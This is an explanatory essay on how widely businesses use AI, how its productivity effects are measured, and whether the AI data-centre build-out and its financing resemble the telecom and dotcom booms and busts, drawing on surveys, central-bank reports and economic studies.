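About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. Other recent surveys give figures from 7% to more than 70%. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption* (Weistroffer, 2026), a feature for the European Central Bank (ECB), covers several of these surveys. They are not directly comparable because they differ in their definitions, populations and questions, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

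The feature uses a survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. The ECB runs its own survey, summarised in ECB (2026). The polling company Gallup publishes quarterly figures on employees, most recently in Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. Chalfant (2026), *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, covers a separate study that Gallup worked on with two non-profit groups. *AI and Time at Work*, by Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), uses a survey of 38,375 American adults that researchers at Northeastern University ran in the summer of 2026.

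| Survey | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses in the US, Census Bureau, 2026 | Any business use in the previous two weeks | About 25% |
| Businesses in the EU, Eurostat, 2025 | At least one AI technology | About 20% |
| Companies in the euro area, ECB, late 2025 | Any use, including experiments | 71% |
| The same companies | "Significant" use | 7% |
| Employees in the US, Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | At least a few times a year | 53% |
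| Workers in the US, Northeastern, summer of 2026 | At least once a month | 45% |
| Employees in the US, Gallup and partners, 2026 | At least once a week | 28% |
| Employees in the US, Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Daily | 16% |

The four figures for American workers are consistent with each other, although they come from three studies. The share falls steadily as the minimum frequency of use rises from a few times a year to every day.

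Much of the difference between the business surveys comes from how they count large companies. Suppose a town has nine shops with five employees each and one factory with 955. If only the factory uses AI, then 10% of businesses use it, but more than 95% of employees work for a business that does. The Census Bureau would count the factory as one business among ten. The ECB gives more weight to companies with more employees, which raises its figure, and it also counts occasional experiments. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites Stanford University for the widely quoted 2024 figure of 78%, which came from a McKinsey survey of managers, many of them at large companies.

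Small changes in a survey's wording also affect its results. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. It then asked about use in any business function, and the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 17%. A company that used a chat assistant only to write job advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

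### What intensive users do differently

In 2000, about one in seven American workplaces that used the internet had changed their operations around it. Europe showed a similar pattern with AI in 2025, when about one in ten euro area companies that used it called their use significant. The comparison is loose because the American researchers judged companies by what they had installed, while the ECB relied on managers' own descriptions.

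Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia (2026), in *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?*, found that 84% of intensive users had invested in AI, compared with only 33% of moderate users. An employee can start using a free assistant without any investment, so the two-thirds of moderate users that hadn't invested may have had no initial productivity dip to recover from. The obstacle companies cited most often was a shortage of AI skills (40%), followed by AI's limited usefulness for their business (28%) and poor fit with existing systems (26%). If AI isn't useful to a company, the J-curve gives no reason to expect gains later.

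Competition seems to push companies towards intensive use of AI, much as Wal-Mart pushed its rivals. Managers whose estimate of the share of similar companies investing in AI was 10 percentage points higher were about 1.9 points more likely to work at a company that used it intensively. Some of that link could run the other way, since managers who use AI heavily may be more likely to notice competitors doing the same.

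### The effect on profit, output and jobs

Individuals report gains from AI far more often than their employers do. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, eight in ten respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% of organisations reported any positive effect on operating profit, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. That share had not grown since the previous year.

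The Northeastern survey suggests one reason for the gap. Only 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of the hours saved. If a company of 100 people has nine such workers spread over six departments, no department can manage with one fewer person, and the company may not notice the extra time. Gallup's findings are similar. Frequent users were doing the same jobs a little faster. They spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they collaborated, as Kemp found.

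McKinsey also identified high performers, which credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and describe its value as significant. They make up about 6% of respondents and are much more willing than others to redesign whole workflows, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*. This fits the older research on computers but is weaker evidence, because managers estimated the profit themselves. Those who had gone through a difficult reorganisation had reason to believe it was worthwhile, and McKinsey sells advice on reorganising.

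Studies that use company accounts avoid some of these problems. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, uses data on more than 12,000 European and American companies. Successful companies can more easily afford AI, so comparing users with non-users would exaggerate its effect. The researchers instead matched each European company with similar American ones and used the American companies' rate of adoption to predict the European company's. They estimated that AI raised output per worker by about 4%, with no loss of jobs. The gains were mostly in medium-sized and large companies, and were greater in companies that also spent on training, software and data.

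The method works only if American adoption is related to European productivity through AI alone. If demand for engineering services grew quickly on both continents for some other reason, engineering companies would adopt AI and become more productive at the same time, and the method would wrongly attribute the productivity gain to AI.

*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, an ECB study of about 6,000 companies by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, found no significant overall difference in productivity between companies that used AI and those that didn't, though it did find gains in technology sectors. It used the survey that counts even occasional experiments as use. Such a broad definition can hide a real effect. If one user in ten gains 10% and the other nine gain nothing, the average gain is 1%, which is hard to detect among companies that differ in many other ways. Together,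 the two studies suggest that AI had raised output at some companies by 2025, but they don't establish how much a typical company gained.

Neither study found that AI had reduced employment. In a related ECB analysis, companies that used AI frequently were 4% more likely to hire than those that used it occasionally, according to The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB*. Growing companies both hire people and buy new tools, so AI may not be the cause. These European data end in 2025, before companies handed much of their work to agents. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, some organisations said AI had reduced their workforce, but only about half as many as had expected it to a year earlier.

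### Whether AI needs less reorganisation than the internet did

AI might need less complementary investment because it can do some of the adapting itself. In 2000, a manufacturer that wanted to receive invoices electronically had to persuade every supplier to use the same format. A model can read invoices in twenty different layouts, so the suppliers don't have to change anything. A coding agent can also write the software that connects an old stock system to a new website, work that made up a large part of the furniture maker's hypothetical $300,000.

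An AI system bought to answer a dental practice's phone can hold a conversation on its first day, but it can't book patients until the practice specifies which dentist does extractions, how long each treatment takes and whether someone who missed two appointments may make a third. Receptionists often keep such rules in their heads. AI could draft them from two years of appointment records, saving a consultant's fee, but the owner would still have to check them and decide who deals with a patient booked for the wrong treatment.

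Speeding up one step may also leave the whole process nearly as slow as before. Suppose a sales contract takes ten working days, one for drafting and nine for approval by the lawyers, the finance department and the customer. AI that drafts it in an hour saves less than a tenth of the total. To save more, the company has to change who approves what, and managers may resist losing that authority. ITPro reports that the consultancy Accenture found companies were adding AI faster than they were changing their processes.

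The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI has made reorganisation cheaper for companies without large IT departments. Forman and colleagues note that in 2000 very small workplaces rarely used the internet for more than the basics, presumably because few could pay for the work of adapting. Significant use of AI, by contrast, is about as common among small euro area companies as among large ones, and twice as common among young companies. Cheaper reorganisation could explain this pattern, but some of the young companies were probably founded to sell AI.

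AI agents improved greatly between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, but the share of high performers stayed at about 6%. If AI could do most of the reorganising, that share should have started to rise. However, one year is a short time for a large company to change how it works, so the 2027 and 2028 surveys will be a better test.

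## Overbuilt networks and data centres

Network and data centre companies can lay a cable or fit out a data centre in a year or two, but the businesses that use a new technology can take years to reorganise around it. The companies can therefore build too much capacity even when the demand they expect is real.

Suppose traffic across an ocean will double in three years, from 50 units to 100. Five companies each expect to win 30% of it, and each lays a cable that can carry 30 units. Each plan looks reasonable, but together the cables can carry 150. During construction, engineers invent equipment that lets every cable carry four times as much, which raises the total to 600. Even though traffic reaches 100 units as forecast, five-sixths of the capacity is unused.

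Prices then collapse, because sending more data through a finished cable costs almost nothing and an owner with interest to pay will accept nearly any price for unused capacity. A company that borrowed $500 million on the assumption that prices would hold can't repay the loan, even though its cable works and has customers.

### The American telecom boom

Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, and many new companies began building networks. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom that began in 1997 to changes in regulation and technology. These changes made the market very hard to forecast, and the forecasts were badly wrong. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was among the worst.

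The main technical advance was a way of sending many colours of light through one glass fibre, with each colour carrying its own data. In the mid-1990s a fibre typically carried 2.5 billion bits per second. By 2001 new equipment could send 80 colours at 10 billion bits per second each, about 320 times as much. Competing companies could all multiply their capacity without digging up roads.

Many network companies dug up the same roads. Gerena, in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, quotes a consultant who saw companies in Washington, D.C., laying fibre beside what others had put down the month before. The mayor eventually suspended the digging because it disrupted traffic and trade.

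Yearly investment by listed telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026), part of the World Bank's *World Development Report*. By the time of the crash, telecom companies owed about $1 trillion, and 23 of them went bankrupt. Michael Powell, chairman of the American telecommunications regulator, told the Senate in July 2002 that the industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion of market value.

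Only 2.7% of the fibre was in use that year. This figure overstates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than the fibre laid in it. Companies laid spare fibres they did not expect to need for years and put off buying the electronics for them. But they had borrowed as if customers would arrive much sooner.

### Global Crossing

Gary Winnick, a former bond trader, founded Global Crossing in 1997 to lay undersea cables. Its first cable, between the United States and Europe, cost about $750 million and opened in 1998, when capacity was scarce. The company had more than $400 million of revenue that year. It used this success to raise money for a network that eventually reached 27 countries, and the company's market value peaked at about $47 billion.

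Other companies had seen the same opportunity, and four more transatlantic cables opened in 2001, each designed to carry more than ten times the initial capacity of Global Crossing's first cable. Prices on the route fell by more than 90% in about three years. As ordinary sales weakened, Global Crossing traded capacity with other carriers. It would sell capacity on one route to a carrier, buy a similar amount from it on another, and include the payment it received in the sales figures it promoted to investors.

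Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. Its shareholders lost everything, and its lenders lost most of their money. Customers could still use the network during the bankruptcy, and the Singaporean company ST Telemedia bought 61.5% of the business for $250 million in December 2003. Global Crossing had shed most of its old debt, but competition remained so strong that it lost money every year from 2004 to 2010. Level 3, another survivor of the boom, bought it in 2011.

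### Who bought the fibre and what it made cheap

New owners often paid a few cents for each dollar that a network had cost. Columbia Ventures, an American investment company, paid $18 million for a transatlantic cable that had cost close to $1 billion. VSNL, an Indian telephone company, paid $130 million for a worldwide undersea network that had cost more than $2 billion. Iridium had spent about $6 billion on a satellite telephone network, which private investors bought out of bankruptcy for $25 million, according to Caslon. At such low prices, a network could cover its costs with far fewer customers than its builders had needed.

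American universities leased unused fibres for a research network called National LambdaRail, and from about 2005 Google acquired fibre to connect its data centres. Cheap undersea capacity lowered the cost of running call centres and software offices in India for American customers.

Online video benefited from the fall in connection prices. William Norton, who studies how networks trade traffic, estimated that the US price of connecting to the wider internet fell from $675 a month for each megabit per second in 2000 to $12 in 2008. If a website used its connection evenly all month, sending an hour of video at one megabit per second would have cost about 92 cents in 2000 and less than 2 cents in 2008. Advertising could hardly have covered the earlier cost for a free site such as YouTube, which opened in 2005.

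The surplus fibre only partly caused this fall, since the electronics also improved every year. Most of the fibre ran between cities or under business districts and didn't reach people's homes, so cable and telephone companies still had to spend years upgrading the lines to houses before most families could watch video online.

### The size of the AI build-out

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that investment in AI data centres and their power supply in the United States will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. The table compares this with earlier American construction booms. The historical figures come from Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft.

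| Build-out | Average yearly share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Railways, 1865 to 1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification, 1905 to 1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways, 1956 to 1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecom and fibre, 1996 to 2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, projected for 2025 to 2032 | 3.6% |

The AI figure is a projection based on planned projects, some of which companies may cancel. It was 2.8% in the March draft. For 2026 alone, *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* puts the hyperscalers' spending at about 2% of GDP, still more than double the telecom peak.

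In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) estimate that the rise in AI investment was only half as large, relative to the economy, as the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. But their AI figures stop in mid-2025 and cover only data centres and chip factories, while their 1990s figure includes every business's computers and software. AI spending has grown a great deal since mid-2025. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the five largest hyperscalers invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and are likely to invest more than $800 billion in 2026.

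### From cash to debt

For the first time, that $800 billion is more than the cash the five companies' operations bring in. Smaller builders depend even more on outside money. International Business Times' *Companies Are Spending Billions To Build Data Centers* (2026) reports that CoreWeave and Applied Digital are spending far more on construction than they earn from operations.

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers' bond sales for AI to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. Lagarde (2026), the president of the ECB, wrote to members of the European Parliament that these sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs, but that their effect on other companies had been small and temporary.

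Specialised funds also lend directly to companies, which is known as private credit. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these funds had lent over $200 billion to companies in AI and related fields, at about the same interest rates as other borrowers paid. They infer that either the lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders expect too much, but both groups could be right. If a company is as likely to fail as any other borrower but has a small chance of enormous success, a high share price and an ordinary interest rate are both justified, because lenders get no share of the success.

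### Commitments that don't appear as debt

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how a company can take on a large obligation without reporting a debt. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion cost. Meta will rent the whole site from 2029 under five four-year leases. If Meta leaves early and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference.

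Lenders can therefore rely on either Meta's rent or its guarantee, but neither appeared on Meta's balance sheet when the venture borrowed the money. Under American rules, a company records a lease only when it can start using the property. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that this arrangement will cost Meta over $5 billion more in interest than ordinary bonds would have. In return, Meta reports less debt, which helps its credit rating and share price.

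Three central banks counted such commitments in November 2026. The first two counts in the table come from Lichtenberg (2026), *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, and the third comes from Faisal (2026), *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*.

| Central bank | Companies | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
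| ECB | Eight, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic | Commitments not on balance sheets | Over $4 trillion |
| US Federal Reserve | Seven | Leases not yet started, purchases owed whether used or not, and guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
| Bank of England | Six hyperscalers, including SpaceX | Similar commitments plus existing debt | Just over $4 trillion |

These totals overlap, so they can't be added together, and none of them is an estimate of losses. The ECB's total probably counts some spending more than once. When Anthropic promises to rent computers from Google, and Google promises to rent a building to house them, both promises depend on the same customers. The amount owed to outsiders is smaller than the total, but one company's failure to pay could leave the next short of money.

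The ECB warned that if earnings disappoint, these obligations would gradually appear on balance sheets and damage the companies' credit ratings. Croucher notes that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept up with expectations. Hyperscalers also have profits from older businesses to fall back on, which Global Crossing did not.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

A supplier can also create some of the demand for its products by lending customers the money to buy them. In 1998 Lucent, which made telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a company that sold wireless connections to businesses. Winstar used the loans to buy Lucent's equipment, and Lucent reported the purchases as sales. When Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent.

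Nvidia has similar arrangements on a much larger scale. In August 2026 it set up a $500 billion financing plan with six Wall Street firms, in which it guarantees up to a quarter of some deals, according to *‘The World on its Shoulders’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that the ECB said such deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". Alphabet and Amazon also count gains in the value of their Anthropic shares as income, so a rise in Anthropic's value increases the reported profits of these two suppliers.

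Nvidia can afford larger losses than Lucent could. Even if it had guaranteed a quarter of the $500 billion, that $125 billion would be less than six months' operating profit at its recent rate. But it would have to pay when its customers were in trouble and it was selling fewer chips. Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

### How long the equipment lasts

Fibre from 1999 can still carry data, with newer electronics at each end. An AI chip may also run for many years, but it loses value once newer chips do the same work with less electricity. The rent for an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, fell from as much as $8 an hour to between $2 and $3 within about two years. Companies disagree about how long such equipment stays useful. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

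The difference in lifespan matters because computing equipment is most of a data centre's cost. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical 200-megawatt site costs $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion going to computing equipment, $2.2 billion to the building and $0.4 billion to power connections. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 25, the owner uses up about $1.12 billion of equipment a year but only $0.1 billion of building and power connections. If the equipment lasted only three years, the owner would use up almost $1.9 billion of it a year.

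A buyer who acquired such a site cheaply in 2032 would therefore get old chips, a building and a power connection. The connection could be very valuable, since a new one can take years to arrange. The building might need expensive changes before it could house newer chips. Many older data centres can't house current AI chips, because a rack of them uses well over 100 kilowatts and often needs liquid cooling, while a rack of ordinary servers used 5 to 10 kilowatts.

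Short-lived chips would also make a glut end sooner. Suppose capacity is twice demand, demand grows 20% a year and nobody buys more equipment. If owners retire a fifth of the original chips each year, the surplus disappears within two years. A surplus of fibre, which hardly wears out, would last almost four years. Lenders would still do badly, because the chips would lose much of their value while the surplus lasted.

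### Whether revenue covers the cost

AI computers are busy, whereas most of the fibre laid in the dotcom boom was unused. In the *Exponential View* newsletter article *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate that AI infrastructure revenue is 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They calculate that revenue must grow 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

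The article doesn't give the chips' expected lifespan. If the estimate assumes six years but they last only four, the yearly cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical site would rise about 45%, reducing coverage from 143% to about 99%. The real effect would be smaller, because electricity and staff costs don't depend on how long the chips last.

OpenAI loses more than a dollar for each dollar it earns, so its investors fund part of what it pays for computing. Its spending on computing helps to cover data centres' costs, as dotcoms' advertising once helped Yahoo, but it could shrink quickly if investors stopped funding OpenAI. Coverage of 143% is therefore weaker evidence of demand than it would be if all the revenue came from businesses and consumers who use AI.

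Growth of 64% a year would multiply revenue by 2.7 in two years. Recent growth at the largest cloud companies was 37% at Amazon, 43% at Microsoft and 82% at Google, according to *the 4 trillion dollar ai data center debt wave*, a post on Tunguz's blog. Their sales include older services, so the AI part is probably growing faster. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026, while growth of 64% a year requires only 13% a quarter. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was then about flat for two months.

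A glut could still follow today's shortage of computing power, as one did in telecoms. Data centre builders have some protection that telecom companies lacked. Delays in getting electricity and chips may keep them from all finishing at once, and they can still cancel some chip orders, as Warren and Gildea point out.

### What a glut would mean for businesses that use AI

Most businesses that use AI rent it, so a glut would cost them much less than it would cost the companies that own the equipment. This is a change from the 1990s. Aldasoro and colleagues find that almost all the growth in technology investment then came from companies using the technology. The growth now comes from companies producing the technology.

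A glut of data centres would make computing cheaper. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, of which 30 cents pays for electricity and upkeep and the rest repays its purchase. If nobody would pay more than 50 cents, the owner would still do better to rent it out than to switch it off. Businesses running open-weight models could get most of that saving, while customers of a closed model might get less. Anthropic spends about 15 cents to serve each dollar of revenue, so halving its computing costs would let it cut prices by 7 or 8 cents on the dollar without reducing its profit per sale, and a larger cut would depend on competition.

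Companies that rely on an AI service could lose it even if the equipment survives. NorthPoint, which sold fast internet connections over telephone lines, went bankrupt in January 2001. AT&T bought its equipment but not its customer contracts, and when the network closed that March, more than 100,000 connections went dead, many of them at small businesses. Global Crossing's network, by contrast, kept running through its bankruptcy. A company that has tested its work on a second provider's model could recover faster if its main AI provider shut down.

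Long contracts carry a different risk. A business that commits to fixed spending over three years in exchange for a 20% discount would overpay if prices fell by half in the first year. If investors cut their funding, model providers would also have to train fewer models, so businesses might wait longer for better ones. Economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, so some businesses might get cheaper AI just as their customers bought less from them.

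## How far the comparison between the internet and AI holds

Lessons from the dotcom era apply to AI in business only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. The argument runs as follows:

1. The internet was useful to business, yet investors paid too much for the companies that supplied it.
2. Certain features separated the uses and companies that lasted from those that didn't. They include sales that brought in more than they cost, an advantage that rivals couldn't easily copy, and buyers who could benefit without years of reorganisation.
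3. AI in business resembles the early internet in the relevant ways. Its sellers also face costs on each sale, competitors who copy them, and customers who are slow to change.
4. Therefore, the same features should separate durable AI uses from speculative ones.

### A useful technology and its share prices

In early 2025 the economist Paul Krugman estimated that the surge in information technology from about 1995 to 2005 added perhaps 10% to American output. That figure covers all computing, not just the internet. Investors had priced shares in early internet companies for far larger profits than most of them ever earned. *Technology Bubbles* (Krugman, 2025) describes a similar pattern in British railways in the 1840s. Enthusiasts were right that railways would transform the economy, but railway shares lost most of their value.

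It is harder to show that investors overpaid. In *bubbel trubbel*, Krugman (2026) talked to Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, economists who had advised Democratic presidents. Furman recalled calling Tesla's shares a bubble in April 2017, when the company was worth more than Ford or General Motors but made fewer than 100,000 cars a year. The shares have since risen about 2,000%.

A reasonable bet can fail too, so the argument doesn't depend on investors having been foolish. *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) describes research concluding that a fall in AI shares could be severe whether today's prices are rational or speculative. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that a useful technology can still lose its investors most of their money.

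### Learning from winners

Many supposed lessons of the dotcom era come from Amazon, eBay and Google, which people study because they succeeded. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, use racehorses to show why studying only winners is misleading. If every winner of the Triple Crown, a set of American races, ate more oats than vegetables, that would be no reason to feed a horse oats, because the horses that finished last may have eaten the same. Similarly, Amazon grew fast at a loss, but so did eToys, Webvan and Kozmo, which all failed.

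Comparing winners with losers in the same business, such as Tesco and Webvan, helps, but anyone who already knows which company won can find some difference that seems to explain it. The study of 788 dotcoms avoids this problem because founders sent in their proposals before anyone knew the results. But it measured how much money the companies raised, not what they earned on each sale, so it can't test most of the features in the second premise.

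Some of those features hardly need such a test. A company that keeps losing money on every sale can't become profitable by growing, whatever the technology. Evidence from other industries, including offices and factories before the web, supports the claims that competitors pass savings on to customers and that companies must reorganise before they benefit. Network effects are a less reliable guide, since eBay's kept out a free rival in the United States but not in China.

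The dotcom era is also only one episode. All 788 companies went through the same crash, so they are not 788 separate pieces of evidence about booms. They show which companies coped best when funding stopped, but researchers have to look at other booms to learn how often technology booms end that way.

### Fifty-eight technologies

Goldfarb and Kirsch, who also worked on the study of the 788 dotcoms, examined 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970. They took the list from economists' research on long waves, the decades-long cycles in economic growth, so it included innovations for their importance, whether or not their shares had crashed. Radio shares had a clear boom and bust, and telephone and television shares had milder ones. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation over insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children with diabetes.

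They identify four factors that make a bubble more likely. The table gives an example of each from the book. Much of the AI column comes from Landymore's *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (2026).

| Factor | Example from the book | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about who will profit | In the early 1920s investors could back radio stations, makers of radio sets or makers of broadcasting equipment | Chipmakers, cloud companies, model providers and application companies compete for the profit |
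| Shares in companies devoted to the technology | eToys and other internet companies | Anthropic, listed since November |
| A persuasive story | After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public | SpaceX spoke of a potential $26.5 trillion in AI sales |
| Inexperienced investors | Newcomers made 40% of venture investments in 2000, up from 10% in the early 1990s | Disputed |

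The best illustration is Charles Brush's early electric street light. Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1879, and a few rich local businessmen financed the company that made his lights. They mostly kept their shares, which hardly anyone traded, and no bubble formed. The London stock exchange listed small companies and gave traders two weeks to pay. Shares in companies using the same lights soared there in spring 1882 and then crashed. Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, later passed a law that slowed electric lighting, and London still had little of it well into the 1890s. A crash in share prices can therefore delay a useful technology as well as hurt investors.

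The book's definition of a bubble weakens its conclusions. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust", and call it a bubble only if many inexperienced investors and an identifiable story were also present. Bubbles therefore involve inexperienced investors and stories partly by definition. A fairer test is whether the four factors predict which technologies will have a boom and bust of any kind. The researchers did test their framework on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet. They also discuss technologies that should have produced bubbles but didn't, and claim only that the factors raise the odds.

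In October 2025 Goldfarb told *Wired* magazine that AI scored 8 on the book's scale of 0 to 8. The case has since become stronger in one respect, because the public can now buy shares in a large model provider. The evidence on inexperienced investors is weaker. Krugman remembers bars in the late 1990s showing financial news instead of sport, and sees no such popular obsession now. Established companies do most of the spending on AI.

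Even a perfect score would only forecast share prices. The framework can't identify which uses of AI will last, partly because a list of major innovations leaves out the ones that failed.

### How often build-outs end in a bust

William Gildea's much larger study covers nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 had booms that required companies to build a lot of physical equipment, and three in four of those booms ended in a bust, according to Warren and Gildea. Examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

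The median fall of 58% covers only the booms that ended in a bust. If 150 of 200 booms did, about 75 had falls of at least 58%, or three in eight of all the booms.

Warren and Gildea don't state how large a fall counts as a bust, and the threshold matters for AI. The STAR 50, a Chinese index with many AI companies, fell 40% between June and late October 2026, according to Kedrosky's *Nine Charts on the AI Boom* (2026). American chip shares were more than a third below their June peak after falling 12.25% on 5 November, according to Rastogi's *Dead Load* (2026). Both falls count as busts if the threshold is 30%, but neither does if it is 50%.

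They also don't explain how Gildea found the booms. People write more about booms that end in disaster, so the others are easier to miss. If the study missed 100 booms in which prices simply levelled off, the true rate of busts would be 150 in 300, or half. A technology can also stay in use after a bust. American nuclear plants, for example, still generate almost a fifth of the country's electricity.

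Warren and Gildea write that AI shares two traits with the past busts. Investors can buy shares in companies devoted to it, and outside money, much of it debt, pays for construction. Unlike the builders in those busts, AI companies have so far not expanded ahead of their paying customers.

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compared AI with four earlier booms in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. These were canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dotcoms. In each case a real breakthrough attracted more money than its commercial returns could justify, and a recession followed when investment fell. Because all four are famous booms that ended badly, they show what a bust can do to an economy but not how likely one is.

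Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) cited the report as evidence that the AI boom had "dwarfed" the railway and internet booms. But the BIS chart shows investment as a multiple of its level before each boom, so it doesn't show which boom was largest relative to the economy. On such a chart, spending that rises from $10 billion to $40 billion looks twice as high as spending that rises from $100 billion to $200 billion. Earlier in 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues, also writing for the BIS, judged the risks from AI to be moderate but thought the boom would last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings.

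A BIS working paper offers a reason why such booms recur. Suppose four companies compete for a market worth $400 billion in revenue, and each wins a share in proportion to what it spends. If each spends $25 billion, each receives $100 billion and gains $75 billion. If one of them spends $75 billion instead, it wins half the market and gains $125 billion. The others have to respond, and once all four spend $75 billion, each again receives $100 billion but gains only $25 billion. Although each company's decision was sensible, together they spent an extra $200 billion without increasing their revenue.

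*The AI investment race* (2026) uses a more detailed model of such a race and estimates that AI companies are investing about 50% more than would be efficient. The estimate rises to about three times the efficient level if lower prices would not attract much extra demand. In the model, larger booms also end in deeper busts. These results assume that a few companies will take most of the revenue. Furman doubts that, because people can easily switch from Claude to ChatGPT. If he is right, the companies are competing for market dominance they won't get, which would be worse for their shareholders but better for their customers.

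### Profitable spenders, better models and the market for labour

The third premise, that AI resembles the early internet in the relevant ways, is the most open to dispute. One difference is that the largest spenders on AI are profitable. Streitfeld reports that in October 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said AI companies "actually have business models and profits". But the 1990s boom also had profitable companies, including Cisco, Microsoft and Intel, which were each worth about $500 billion at their peaks. All three survived, though Cisco's shares did not regain their 2000 high until December 2025.

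Past profits don't guarantee safety either when spending grows this fast. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) that even the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. That seems pessimistic, because these companies could build less next year, although long leases limit how quickly they could cut back. Krugman raises a more modest concern that a company such as Google, which already dominates its market, may end up with the same customers and higher costs if it invests in AI mainly to keep competitors out.

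Profits make the biggest AI companies less likely to close as Webvan did, but a company that survives can still end a particular use of its technology. Yahoo survived the crash but shut down Broadcast.com's service.

AI models also improve so fast that a use which fails this year may work next year. The internet improved too, so a 1999 prediction that few people would watch films online was reasonable given the connections of the time but wrong ten years later. With AI, such a judgement can go out of date in months, so a failed trial from early 2025 is weak evidence about what the same product could do now.

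But better technology fixes only some failures. A contract-checking tool that misses clauses may improve with the next model, but no improvement in websites would have persuaded the makers of peanut butter to accept Priceline's low bids. The promise that the next model will solve a problem also needs evidence. It is reasonable to expect the next model to make fewer mistakes if a telephone system's share of wrong bookings has fallen from 20% to 10% to 5% over three models, but not if it has stayed near 20%.

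Improvements in AI may not help a seller, since its rivals improve too. Furman compares new models to cars that go 1,000 miles an hour instead of 200. Racing drivers want the new car, but most people are happy with the old one. So although rapid progress is a good reason to doubt that a use has failed for good, it gives little reason to expect the current seller to profit.

The last difference is the size of the market. BIS notes that AI competes directly with people's cognitive abilities, which earlier technologies did not. American employers pay about $15 trillion a year in wages and benefits, whereas American shops sold about $3 trillion of goods in 2000 and kept less than a third of that for their own costs and profits. Even if AI can do only a small part of people's work, it could replace far more spending than online shops could.

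Companies selling AI could earn far less than the wages it replaces, though. Suppose a clerk costs $50,000 a year, and AI can do the same work with $2,000 of computing. If several companies sell the service, competition might bring the price down to $3,000. Replacing a million clerks would then remove $50 billion of wages but give the sellers only $3 billion of revenue. The businesses that buy the service, and eventually their own customers, would keep the other $47 billion.

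There is some evidence that AI is affecting jobs. BIS finds that American sectors more exposed to AI have had faster productivity growth and slower employment growth than others. This comparison can't rule out other causes, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. BIS also models a scenario in which AI replaces workers on a very large scale. Workers who lose their jobs buy less, so companies may have too few customers to justify automating the next task.

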